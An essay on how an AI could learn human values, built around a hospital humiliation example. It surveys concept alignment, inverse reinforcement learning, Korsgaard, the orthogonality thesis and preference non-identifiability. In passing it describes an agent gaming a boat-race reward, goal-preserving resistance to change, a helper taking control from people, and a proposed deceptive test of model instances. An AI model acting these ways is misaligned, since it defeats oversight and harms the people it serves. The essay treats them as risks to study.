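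The hypothesis is most convincing for things that greatly affect what happens next, whoever is watching, such as injury, hunger and death. It is also fairly convincing for humiliation, provided the other mind has to predict people or their writing. It is weakest where a concept's boundary depends on what people think matters, as with the ambush or the mocking speech at a leaving party. Such cases led McDowell to doubt that an outsider could find a pattern in what value words apply to. The post also mentions the concern of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI system might share none of our reflective concepts, and Charlie Steiner's concern that the concepts behind human values will be too numerous. Researchers can measure whether separately trained systems form the same concepts.

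Even if the hypothesis is right, a mind that finds our concept of humiliation may still use it as the skilled bully does.

### Concept alignment

Differences between models can also make an observer misjudge what someone wants. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who is walking through a city to get coffee and prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

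Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, typically makes this mistake. Given a person's path ζ, the observer asks which reward function *R* would best explain it:

*P*(*R* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*) × *P*(*R*)

To calculate *P*(ζ | *R*), the observer assumes that the person plans with the true facts about which actions lead where, written *T*. Rane and colleagues instead let the person plan with a simplified picture of the situation, *T̃*, which they call a construal. The observer then infers *R* and *T̃* together.

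They also derive a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × (largest reward) × (largest difference between *T* and *T̃*)

Here γ is the fraction of weight kept with each further step into the future. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 90, and if γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. A small misunderstanding about the situation can therefore lead to a very large error about values when the person plans far ahead. The formula gives only the worst-case error, so it can't be used to estimate how large the error usually is.

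Rane and colleagues tested whether the error occurs in practice by simulating people walking through mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks in the mazes had pale notches that people could walk through. One simulated person preferred pink but didn't understand the notches, so reached the pink goal in only one maze out of three. The standard method produced a high-confidence inference that this person preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the person's construal correctly identified the preference for pink.

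The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 human participants and asked whether each walker had noticed the notches and preferred the pink goal. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% correctly identified the preferred goal, compared with 70% in the difficult one. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's answers and at 0.76 with the standard method's.

Those correlations rest on only four scenarios, so the difference between them means little. The 70% is better evidence, because most participants got the right answer where the standard method was confidently wrong. But the instructions told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The researchers also knew which feature a walker might miss and built it into the joint method. Someone watching a real hospital isn't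 told what the people there might miss. If a surgeon corrects nurses loudly at the bedside, the observer would have to think of the possibility that he believes the patient is asleep.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can attempt to share values. For example, young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult and a child may therefore find it hard to agree on how to share the juice fairly.

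The example seems to support a weaker conclusion. The child who protests that her sister got the tall glass may care about fairness as much as the adult does, but she lacks the concept of volume. Two minds can apparently share a value and still disagree about what it requires because one misunderstands the situation. They do need to share the concepts that define the value. A child with no idea of a fair share could want more juice, but she couldn't object to the division as unfair.

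### Reward as evidence about one's own values

Even the head nurse may have to infer what she values. People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a surgeon", as if they had been wrong about a fact. But it is unclear what the evidence for such a fact could be, since nobody can work out what to want from a description of the world alone. Wentworth and Lorell suggest in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that the evidence is the brain's reward signals, and that people learn about their values from these signals much as they learn about anything else. Someone may believe that he values power above almost everything else, and then feel far more squeamish than he expected when he gets the chance to gain it by hurting a rival. If he would always have felt that way, his values haven't changed and he was wrong about them.

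Wentworth and Lorell compare values, which these beliefs are about, to an object that exists only in a computer-generated video. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later. The object is "a thing" to the extent that assuming a single object makes the images easier to predict. They argue that values are likewise real to the extent that assuming a consistent valuation makes a person's reward signals easier to predict, and they accept that this could turn out to be false. If the signals themselves shift over a long period, as they may when someone ages or has children, the values have changed. A drug rush does not change a person's values, just as a fault in the television does not change the object in the video.

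Readers raised several objections:

- **Drugs.** Some users say that they love a drug, and don't regard it as interfering with their rewards. One commenter argued that people call a rush interference when they dislike the thought of themselves pursuing it. If so, the distinction between good and bad evidence comes from a person's self-image, and prediction alone doesn't supply it.
- **Salt.** Rats normally dislike very salty food but seek it out when their bodies are short of salt. A commenter thought it more illuminating to say that the rats value a stable internal balance throughout. The reply was that the theory agrees, as long as this is the simplest way to account for all the rewards.
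- **Upbringing.** A child whose friends admire hard work may come to find dutiful work rewarding, while the same child in another family would have learned to enjoy puzzles. The commenter wasn't sure how people could tell which of these influences they endorse.
- **Chosen rewards.** Suppose that a person loses all her reward signals and gets a device for programming new ones. She would presumably use her values to choose the rewards, so the rewards could no longer be the source of her values. The reply compared her to an engineer who restores a lost database from a temporary copy. The database is still the normal source of the information, even though the copy was used once to rebuild it.

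The reply about chosen rewards is reasonable for humans, who can rarely edit their rewards, but less helpful for a machine that could edit its rewards every day. According to the same reply, a mind that had never had values or rewards would have no reason to choose any particular ones. If that is right, nobody could pass on a value to such a mind just by describing the value.

The objection about upbringing seems the most serious for the head nurse's value. A surgeon who trained where ridicule earned laughter may get a real thrill from ridiculing people. If most of his signals fit this pattern, the theory implies that he values humiliating people, and that any later regret is either weak evidence about his values or a change in them. Many people would rather say that his training had corrupted him, but the theory has no obvious way to express this.

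### Sotala's proposal

Sotala also connects values with reward, but gives feelings a different role. In reinforcement learning, the reward is what an agent receives now, while the value of a state depends on the rewards the agent can expect to get from there. For a hungry person, a kitchen with a full fridge has a high value before she has eaten anything. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The brain stores this value at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that a concept carries.

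Affect does behave somewhat like a stored value. It changes with the state of the body, as it does in the rats that need salt. It also spreads backwards from a bad event to whatever leads up to it. A junior nurse whom a surgeon mocked on a ward round might come to dread rounds, and then the corridor where they begin.

On Sotala's account, the head nurse's value is her concept of humiliation together with the unpleasant feeling attached to it. Wentworth and Lorell would treat the feeling as evidence about her value, which she could discount if she had reason to think it misleading. Their account makes it easier to explain how someone can be wrong about her own values, while Sotala's makes it easier to say where the value is. He proposes that an AI system could learn a person's values by mapping her concepts and the feelings attached to them, then estimate how she would come to feel about a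 new situation. It could check its own plans in the same way, and would not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if her present values opposed that.

Sotala acknowledges gaps in his account. People can want things without liking them, as in some compulsions, and he focuses on liking mainly because it seems closer to what matters to them. The account does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, and he says it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions. It also does not solve the pointers problem, since a helper who knows that someone has a feeling attached to the concept "ghost" still does not know what to do in a world without ghosts.

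*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the assumption, made in much of this work, that a single function could represent a person's values. It argues that organisms judge what is good or bad through many separate mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation, so no one utility function can combine them. This is a good reason not to think that *u* literally describes the head nurse. But each of her mechanisms would still have to respond to something, and whichever mechanism makes her wince at ridicule responds to a state of the junior nurse that she can only infer.

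## The view that reason fixes values, and the view that human history does

If evolution gave humans the mechanisms that make them wince at ridicule, a mind with a different past may lack them. Rationalists about value think this matters less than it seems. An intelligent alien could work out arithmetic without being taught. If reason can also establish that humiliating people is wrong, any sufficiently capable mind could discover this, and humans would not need to pass the value on. Others think human values come from accidents in the history of the species and its cultures, so reasoning alone would not lead another mind to them.

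### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to derive moral obligations from the ability to reflect, following Immanuel Kant. A surgeon who feels an urge to mock a junior nurse can step back and ask whether the urge gives him a reason to act. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A reflective being can act on an impulse only if it endorses the impulse as a reason.
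2. It decides what to endorse by consulting its practical identity, a conception of who it is that gives it reasons, such as being a surgeon or a father.
3. People can give up most of these identities, but they cannot give up needing some identity. That need comes from their humanity, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that needs reasons to act.
4. So anyone who acts must value their own humanity.
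5. Reasons are public, so what gives one person a reason can also have a claim on others.
6. So anyone who acts must value other people's humanity too.

If this works, the surgeon who mocks the nurse disregards in someone else the very thing he has to value in himself.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Korsgaard agrees that consistency cannot establish it, because the surgeon can admit that the nurse has a reason to avoid ridicule and still deny that this gives him a reason to hold back. She relies instead on Wittgenstein's argument that any language must be communicable in principle. A word has a meaning only if people can use it wrongly, and someone who names a purely private sensation has no way to check whether they are using the name correctly. Korsgaard thinks reasons work in the same way. She adds that people cannot help taking in one another's words, so once the nurse has called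 out to the surgeon, he can carry on only by ignoring her.

According to Stern (2011), in *The Value of Humanity*, critics have perhaps dismissed this part of the argument most brusquely. John Skorupski objects that an egoist's reasons are not private in Wittgenstein's sense, because other people can understand them and could even accept that they are good reasons for him. For example, a skilled bully's victims may understand exactly why he bullies them.

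Stern also doubts the third premise. He imagines someone urging a loving son to become a ruthless city trader and stop visiting his sick mother. The son knows that a different upbringing would have made him a different person. But the reasons for abandoning her would count only for someone who had already stopped being a loving son, so he may never have to fall back on his humanity in general. Stern prefers a second version of the argument, in which people value their particular identities because these give them a life with reasons in it, and so must value themselves as rational agents. He thinks one form of the argument can succeed on its own terms if we grant Korsgaard's case against values that exist independently of us. But he does not defend the fifth premise, and without it the surgeon has to value only his own rational agency.

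Even if the whole argument works, it does not fully establish the head nurse's value. Korsgaard concludes that alien scientists would share our thin concepts but not necessarily our thick ones. In her view, "good" and "right" are names for problems that every reflective being faces, while thick concepts belong to particular solutions. Dishonour, for example, matters where people identify with their reputation in a small social world. Humiliation seems similar. An alien might work out that it should respect other rational beings, but it would still have to learn from people why a trophy for speed insulted a slow nurse. A rationalist of Korsgaard's kind should therefore accept that humans have something to pass on.

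### Knowledge that might change what a mind wants

*What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, takes a different route. It contrasts followers of David Hume, who think that learning about the world tells people how to satisfy their desires but shouldn't change them, with Kantians, who think that knowledge should change desires and that rational beings will eventually want the same things. (A reader objected that Hume allowed for more change than this. Someone who wants a glass of gin and learns that the glass contains petrol will stop wanting it.) The essay then asks about superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human:

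1. A superintelligence could reliably benefit people only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to have goals that can fail, experiences that can hurt and relationships that can go badly.
2. Only a rational agent could understand this.
3. If Kant was right, the values of rational agents converge.
4. So, if Kant was right, the values of reliably friendly superintelligences would converge.

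The essay suggests how this might happen. Every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps with any goal. A superintelligence trying to understand the universe completely might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that knowledge might lead any rational agent to abandon its earlier desires.

That last suggestion is the weakest part of the case, and the essay offers it only as a possibility. An agent that studies the universe to make more paperclips could learn what the universe is for and still go on making paperclips. The bully is also a problem for the third premise, because he plans well and knows first-hand how humiliation feels, yet does not share the head nurse's value. A Kantian can reply that he has not reasoned far enough. To test this, we would need a way to tell whether someone has reasoned far enough that doesn't rely on whether they have become kind.

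Convergence might also be bad for people, according to the essay. Superintelligences could settle on values that treat humans as irrelevant, and even one designed to be friendly might reluctantly set humans aside. So even if reason fixes values, people cannot assume that those values would match their own.

### The orthogonality thesis

Many writers on AI risk think a very intelligent machine need not arrive at any particular values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent, however intelligent it is, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. For example, an AI's final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

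Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man might still be excellent at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays, and Bostrom's thesis requires only that kind of intelligence.

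The thesis therefore conflicts with rationalism less than people often think. Bostrom allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent could still plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to understand them. Korsgaard could reply that such an agent is not fully rational, or that it never reflects on its impulses and so falls outside her argument. Either reply would save her theory, but neither would make the agent less dangerous.

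Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a powerful system any goal they liked, and we cannot infer from it which goals a particular training method will probably produce. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing among other things that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

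If the thesis is true, a mind could perfectly understand the value of not humiliating people without sharing it. It could also share it, since "any final goal" includes kind ones. But Bostrom gives a reason to expect that explaining a value to a mind will rarely change the final goals it already has. An agent whose final goals change will stop working towards its present ones, so it usually has reason to prevent the change.

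He also describes exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new final goal because others can see its goals and will cooperate only if they like them. Suppose nurses could read their ward manager's motives and refused to work for anyone who did not care about nurses for their own sake. A manager who worried about staff turnover would then have a reason to become someone who did care. People can't easily change their goals in this way, but software might be able to if it could edit its own goals and show them to others.

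### The contingency argument

A machine could have almost any goal, but how likely it is to have humane ones is a separate question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it very unlikely without deliberate and difficult work. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they trace human kindness to a shortcut in the evolution of the brain.

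Early humans needed to tell friends from people who were about to betray them. Other people's brains were too complicated to predict from scratch, but each person could use their own similar brain as a model by imagining having someone else's knowledge and wishes. What they imagined also affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else's toe is hit by a rock. Friendship, romantic love and love of family then blurred together into a general goodwill that could extend to anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that aliens who had been better at mathematics when they began living in groups might instead have evolved to favour relatives according to the exact fraction of ancestry they shared. Such aliens might never have developed a general goodwill.

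Engineers train most current AI systems, including language models, by gradient descent. A program measures the error in the system's output and calculates how a tiny change to each of the system's numerical settings would affect that error. It then adjusts all the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A system trained this way does not begin with a humanlike brain. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn to predict people as things unlike itself.

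Yudkowsky and Soares call their account of empathy "one guess", say that the real story is probably more complex, and offer no experiments to support it. We know from everyday observation that people wince at other people's injuries, and from engineering that gradient descent does not start from a human brain. The guess is that wincing began as a by-product of predicting rivals. If it began with the care of infants, for example, the contrast with machines would still hold, because gradient descent does not involve raising infants either.

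Yudkowsky and Soares compare minds to arms. A human arm needs blood, but a robot arm can lift things without it. The comparison supports their claim that a machine could predict people without wincing at their pain. But it also leaves open that a machine without the human mechanism for caring could come to care about people through another.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that human values also depend on accidents of culture. They think the belief that all people are equal before God played an important part in ending most slavery, and that it spread partly because Christians felt obliged to convert foreigners. This is better supported than the account of empathy, since historians have records of what abolitionists said. But history happened only once, so we cannot rule out that people would have reached the same conclusion without the religion. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there are probably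 other ways to arrive at universal kindness. They also reject the idea that we could simply raise an AI like a child, because human culture acted on human brains, and another kind of mind would have responded differently at every stage.

The best reply is that language models start within human culture. Their training texts include abolitionist sermons, so a model can learn the results of those accidents without going through them, just as a schoolchild can learn algebra without repeating the centuries of work that produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this kind of training only in passing, when they say that universal kindness is much more likely to arise in an alien society than in an AI trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

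They could answer that the same texts contain the surgeon's jokes and the slave owners' defences of slavery, which a model also has to predict, and that becoming good at predicting kind people need not make it kind. This seems right, so training on human text gives us much more reason to expect a model to understand human values than to share them.

The reply still weakens the contingency argument. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values, which is plausible if programmers have to spell out the goal. But the developers of a language model can use further training to favour considerate patterns it has already learned, rather than recreate empathy from scratch, although this might produce only considerate wording.

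### Street's dilemma

Realists about value hold that some things are good, or give people reasons to act, whatever attitudes anyone has, even after reflection. If they are right, the contingent history of human values need not matter, because it could have led people to truths that other minds could also find. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that evolution makes realism hard to believe.

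Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. People in very different cultures tend to think that they have reason to survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite attitudes would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help those who have groomed them or taken their side. Street thinks selection acted on simple inclinations rather than whole moral judgements, and that these inclinations then influenced the judgements people made once they had language. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that the situation demanded killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She stresses that the details are speculative and that her argument depends on the outline being correct.

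Realists then have to say how natural selection relates to the truths about value. If there is no relation, selection could have led people to those truths only by luck. Realists may hope that reflection has corrected selection's errors. Street replies that people can test a value judgement only against other value judgements and the non-evaluative facts. If selection distorted all their value judgements, they would be using distorted judgements to correct each other.

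Alternatively, realists can say that selection favoured ancestors who recognised truths about value, much as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. A creature that feels it should return favours tends to get more help and leave more offspring whether or not it really should return them, so the supposed truth adds nothing to the explanation.

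Some philosophers defend the connection that Street rejects. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. *Reason monolithism* (2023), by contrast, argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism avoids Street's dilemma because it needs no such connection, but that it faces another version of the dilemma.

A more general reply, which *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes as common, is that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and hardly anyone thinks that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street's defenders can point out that beliefs about predators helped our ancestors largely because they were true, whereas minding ridicule could have helped them whether or not ridicule is bad. That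 explains why people are fairly reliable about predators, but it is less clear that it explains how they could know an attitude-independent truth about what counts as good evidence, so the reply is still fairly strong.

Street's point about reflection is harder for a rationalist to avoid when the other mind is a machine. A machine looking for truths about value would have to judge some evaluations by others, and its first evaluations would have come from its training. Unless reflection leads to the same conclusions from every starting point, the machine's conclusions would depend on what people had already passed on to it. Korsgaard is less exposed to Street's dilemma, because she thinks obligations come from what agents must endorse to act, so she does not need natural selection to have tracked truths about value. She still has to justify the step from valuing oneself to valuing others.

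Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. On that view, creatures with a very different history could have very different values without being mistaken, and they could learn what matters to humans only by learning about humans.

### What debunking arguments imply for AI

Street's argument is an evolutionary debunking argument, one that uses the origins of people's values to undermine their justification for holding them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief might still be true, but she has lost her justification for it.

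Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments could affect which values we should want an AI to have. If one showed that all human values were hopelessly mistaken, nobody could make even a reasonable guess about what to aim for. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible. Narrower arguments, against the desire for revenge or the habit of favouring one's own species, might lead developers to leave out particular values. Developers cannot avoid the issue by aiming at whatever people prefer, because people may prefer an AI that takes good debunking arguments into account.

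Even a bad argument could matter if it convinced an AI. Suppose an assistant trained to be considerate reads that people mind humiliation only because ancestors who lost standing also lost allies. It might conclude that humiliation isn't really bad and stop trying to avoid humiliating people. We could object that ridicule still makes people suffer, but someone could make a similar argument against the belief that suffering is bad.

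Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep such arguments away from a capable system, since it could find them online or work them out itself. Training it to accept them all would make its values unstable. If developers trained it to accept only the good ones, it might draw the wrong lesson. For example, an AI that learned to reject prejudice against other species might also reject people's special concern for friends and family. It might also come to distrust its own values, knowing that humans had chosen them.

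Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous system safe. This is convincing if the system's values are already tolerable. If they aren't, caution preserves the mistakes in them, so Dale and Saad also want human overseers to be able to correct those mistakes.

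Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. They sketch a test using three copies of GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, trained to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. (Utilitarians judge actions by how much good they do overall, while deontologists think some actions are wrong even when they do more good.) They would show the members invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of evolution, then have them vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The members wouldn't know that the person was hypothetical.

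Dale and Saad acknowledge that the design works only where doing nothing is fairly safe, which it isn't when driving on a motorway. The design also needs members that make different mistakes. Three copies of one model might all accept the same bad argument because they learned from the same texts, even if they had learned to talk differently.

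## Whether behaviour and speech reveal what someone values

Three copies of a model could learn to talk like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense without differing in what they value. Philosophers disagree about whether an observer could always find out what a mind values. Davidson and Dennett think that if we knew everything a creature would do and say in every situation, we would know everything about its values. Their critics think two minds could do and say the same things in every situation and still value different things. Lewis holds an intermediate view, because he also takes into account the inner states that cause behaviour. Computer scientists face the same question when they try to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and some of their results are precise enough to test the philosophers' answers.

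### Inferring goals from conduct

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The programmer can get this function wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to score highly by crashing round in circles, and never finished the race. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from a person's behaviour to a reward function. It misread one of the simulated walkers in the mazes.

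Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe how these methods developed. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the first ones, which looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If private correction is worth 2 to the head nurse and public correction 0, she will choose private correction about 88% of the time (odds of *e*² to 1). An occasional lapse therefore has little effect on the inference.

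Mistakes that people make regularly are more misleading about their values than random ones. Suppose someone snaps at juniors at the end of every night shift and regrets it every time. A method that assumes noisy rationality will treat this as evidence that she values snapping at juniors at that hour.

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what she values. If we double all her rewards, or add 5 to each, she makes the same choices, but this is harmless because her preferences keep the same order. Other ambiguities disappear when we see someone in more situations. A manager who praises nurses in public may want to encourage them or to impress the director, so we could watch what he does when the director is away. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in general terms the ambiguity that remains. If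 two reward functions lead to the same behaviour under an inference method's assumptions about how people plan, the method cannot distinguish them. This often doesn't matter, because a helper can use any reward function that makes the same courses of action best.

### Three explanations of the same conduct

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens when we don't know how rational the person is. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π lists what she does in every possible situation. The reward function *R* represents what she wants. The planner *p* is whatever turns her wants into conduct, including all her biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if

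*p*(*R*) = π

They also suppose that the observer already knows the whole of π, so watching her for longer would reveal nothing new. Their first result is that the observer still cannot infer anything about *R* from π, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can produce π whatever the reward function is.

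For example, take a nurse who always corrects a colleague in private. If other people can hear, she waits and talks to him in the office. If nobody else can hear, she speaks at once. Here are three explanations of her conduct, with invented rewards between −1 and 1:

| What she values | How she chooses | Speak now, others can hear | Wait, others can hear | Speak now, nobody else can hear | Wait, nobody else can hear |
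|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Highest reward | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Humiliation | Lowest reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Nothing | Fixed routine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rational nurse who values dignity waits to speak to her colleague when others can hear, and otherwise speaks at once. A contrary nurse, who wants to humiliate her colleague but always does the opposite of what she wants, makes the same choices. So does a nurse acting only from habit, who doesn't want anything. If we added more situations, all three explanations would still predict the same choices.

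Now suppose the hospital asks a program to take over telling staff about their mistakes, in whatever way best serves the nurse's values. The program should send each person a private message if she values dignity, or read the mistakes out at the morning meeting if she values humiliation. If she values nothing, either will do, and the program may pick a noticeboard because it is cheap.

If the program reads the mistakes out and she values dignity, it scores −1 when it could have scored 1. That is a loss of 2, the largest possible on this scale. If it tossed a coin instead, its average score would be 0 and its expected loss 1, whether she values dignity or humiliation. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the helper does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

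Under the contrary explanation, the nurse makes the wrong choice every time, so a program that relied on it would have reason to stop her from choosing at all. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine serving an irrational person's reward function as well as possible would take control away from that person. Most people would object by appealing to self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism does not represent.

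### Why simplicity does not settle it

The contrary nurse is a ridiculous hypothesis, and scientists usually reject such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their second result is that choosing the simplest explanation by this measure doesn't reliably lead to the sensible one.

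Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can calculate the policy from them with a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a short extra instruction is also enough to build some odd pairs from the policy, which makes these pairs about as simple as any pair can be. One is the creature of habit, which follows the policy and has rewards of zero. Another is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else. This second agent never makes a mistake, so the head nurse's outburst after a night shift would count as a complete success.

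The contrary nurse needs a separate argument. We get her from the nurse who values dignity by reversing both every reward and the way she chooses. The two reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program. The reversed explanation therefore has nearly the same complexity as the true one.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the true pair, making that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little space. They also argue that counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

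They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the odd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, people's offers for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A complete planner would have to specify how large this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This part of the argument is weaker. It shows that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might work by combining wants with biases. The true pair would then be among the simplest. A similar trick would also produce bad physics, by replacing the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. But the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Two minus signs that cancel out don't change a theory's predictions, so a physicist can usually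 ignore them, but a helper can't, because it takes the reward function out of the pair and acts on that alone.

### What people assume about one another

People attribute motives to one another all the time, and they often agree about them. Nobody on the ward would consider the possibility that the nurse is contrary. Since the results apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. Some concern which rewards are likely, and others what counts as roughly rational. Lewis's principles of charity and humanity serve the same purpose.

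We could rule out the contrary nurse and the creature of habit just by assuming that people don't systematically frustrate their own wishes and that they want something. But many other odd explanations would remain. For example, the nurse might act from habit in the mornings and care about dignity in the afternoons. Each further assumption would exclude some of these explanations, but it is unclear how many assumptions we would need, or whether anyone could list them all. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few will be enough if there is plenty of data.

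People also differ in the assumptions they use to explain behaviour. A 1984 study found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. If a surgeon shouts at a junior, one observer may blame his character and another the pressure he is under, and they would tell a helper different things about what he wants. So shared assumptions may help us rule out bizarre interpretations more reliably than they help us choose between ordinary ones.

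Armstrong and Mindermann compare their first result to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what the nurse wants is a fact about her psychology, even if we can't infer it from her behaviour alone. Interpretationists can accept the mathematics and say that the shared assumptions are part of what "value" means. On their view, someone who seriously proposes that the nurse longs to humiliate people but always does the opposite of what she wants has misunderstood the word. Critics will reply that the assumptions are only good guesses about something hidden inside her. On either view, a machine without these assumptions could not learn what people value by watching their behaviour, however long it watched.

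### Asking her

Asking the nurse what she values fits LaCroix's view that robust alignment needs linguistic communication, but her answers are also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes them. Suppose she says, "I don't want anyone to feel small." The nurse who values dignity says this because it is true. The contrary nurse wants to tell us the truth about herself, so she says the opposite. The creature of habit says it as part of its routine. To use her words as evidence, we have to assume that she usually tries to say what is true and that her words mean what we take them to mean. Davidson's interpreter faced the same difficulty in trying to work out meanings and beliefs together.

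Even honest people don't always report their values reliably. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research from 1983 in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. For example, a nurse who has just described her worst day as a student might rate dignity above efficiency, then reverse that ranking after a question about waiting times.

Speech is still more useful than this suggests. The assumption that people mostly mean what they say is short, and it lets us use a huge amount of evidence, including what the nurse says about herself and what novelists, gossips and judges say about other people's motives. A language model could use all of this to learn how people normally interpret one another. The results would still apply, since the model would need some reason to take those interpretations as accurate, but it would need one plausible assumption instead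 of a very long list of them.

### Predicting values from other values

Even observers who interpret everything correctly face another difficulty, because people show their attitudes to only a tiny part of what they care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls the task of predicting the rest from this limited sample the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx, for example, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. Statistics can solve the problem in some areas, such as music, where Spotify uses data on millions of listeners to predict fairly well whether someone will like a band they have never heard. It works much less well for highly personal situations, and not at all for events without precedent.

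People nevertheless make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. He argues that most values are connected in this way. For example, someone might value a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. An observer who knows why she wants the vaccination can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, which a ranking of her options alone would not show.

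He proposes a formula for the value of an outcome *o*:

*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

Here *r*(*o*) is how much the person values the outcome *o* for its own sake. The sum covers every other outcome *x* that *o* might affect, and the impact on each is its expected value if *o* happens minus its expected value if *o* doesn't.

Suppose the head nurse's hospital plans to put up a screen showing the names of staff who have made mistakes. Nobody has ever asked her about screens. She has no feelings about them as such, so *r* is 0. Let a humiliated colleague be worth −10 to her and an unhumiliated one 0. She thinks the screen would raise the chance of humiliation from 10% to 60%. The value of the screen is (0.6 × −10) − (0.1 × −10) = −5, so we can predict that she will oppose it. If the screen showed only the types of mistake and left the chance at 10%, its value would be 0.

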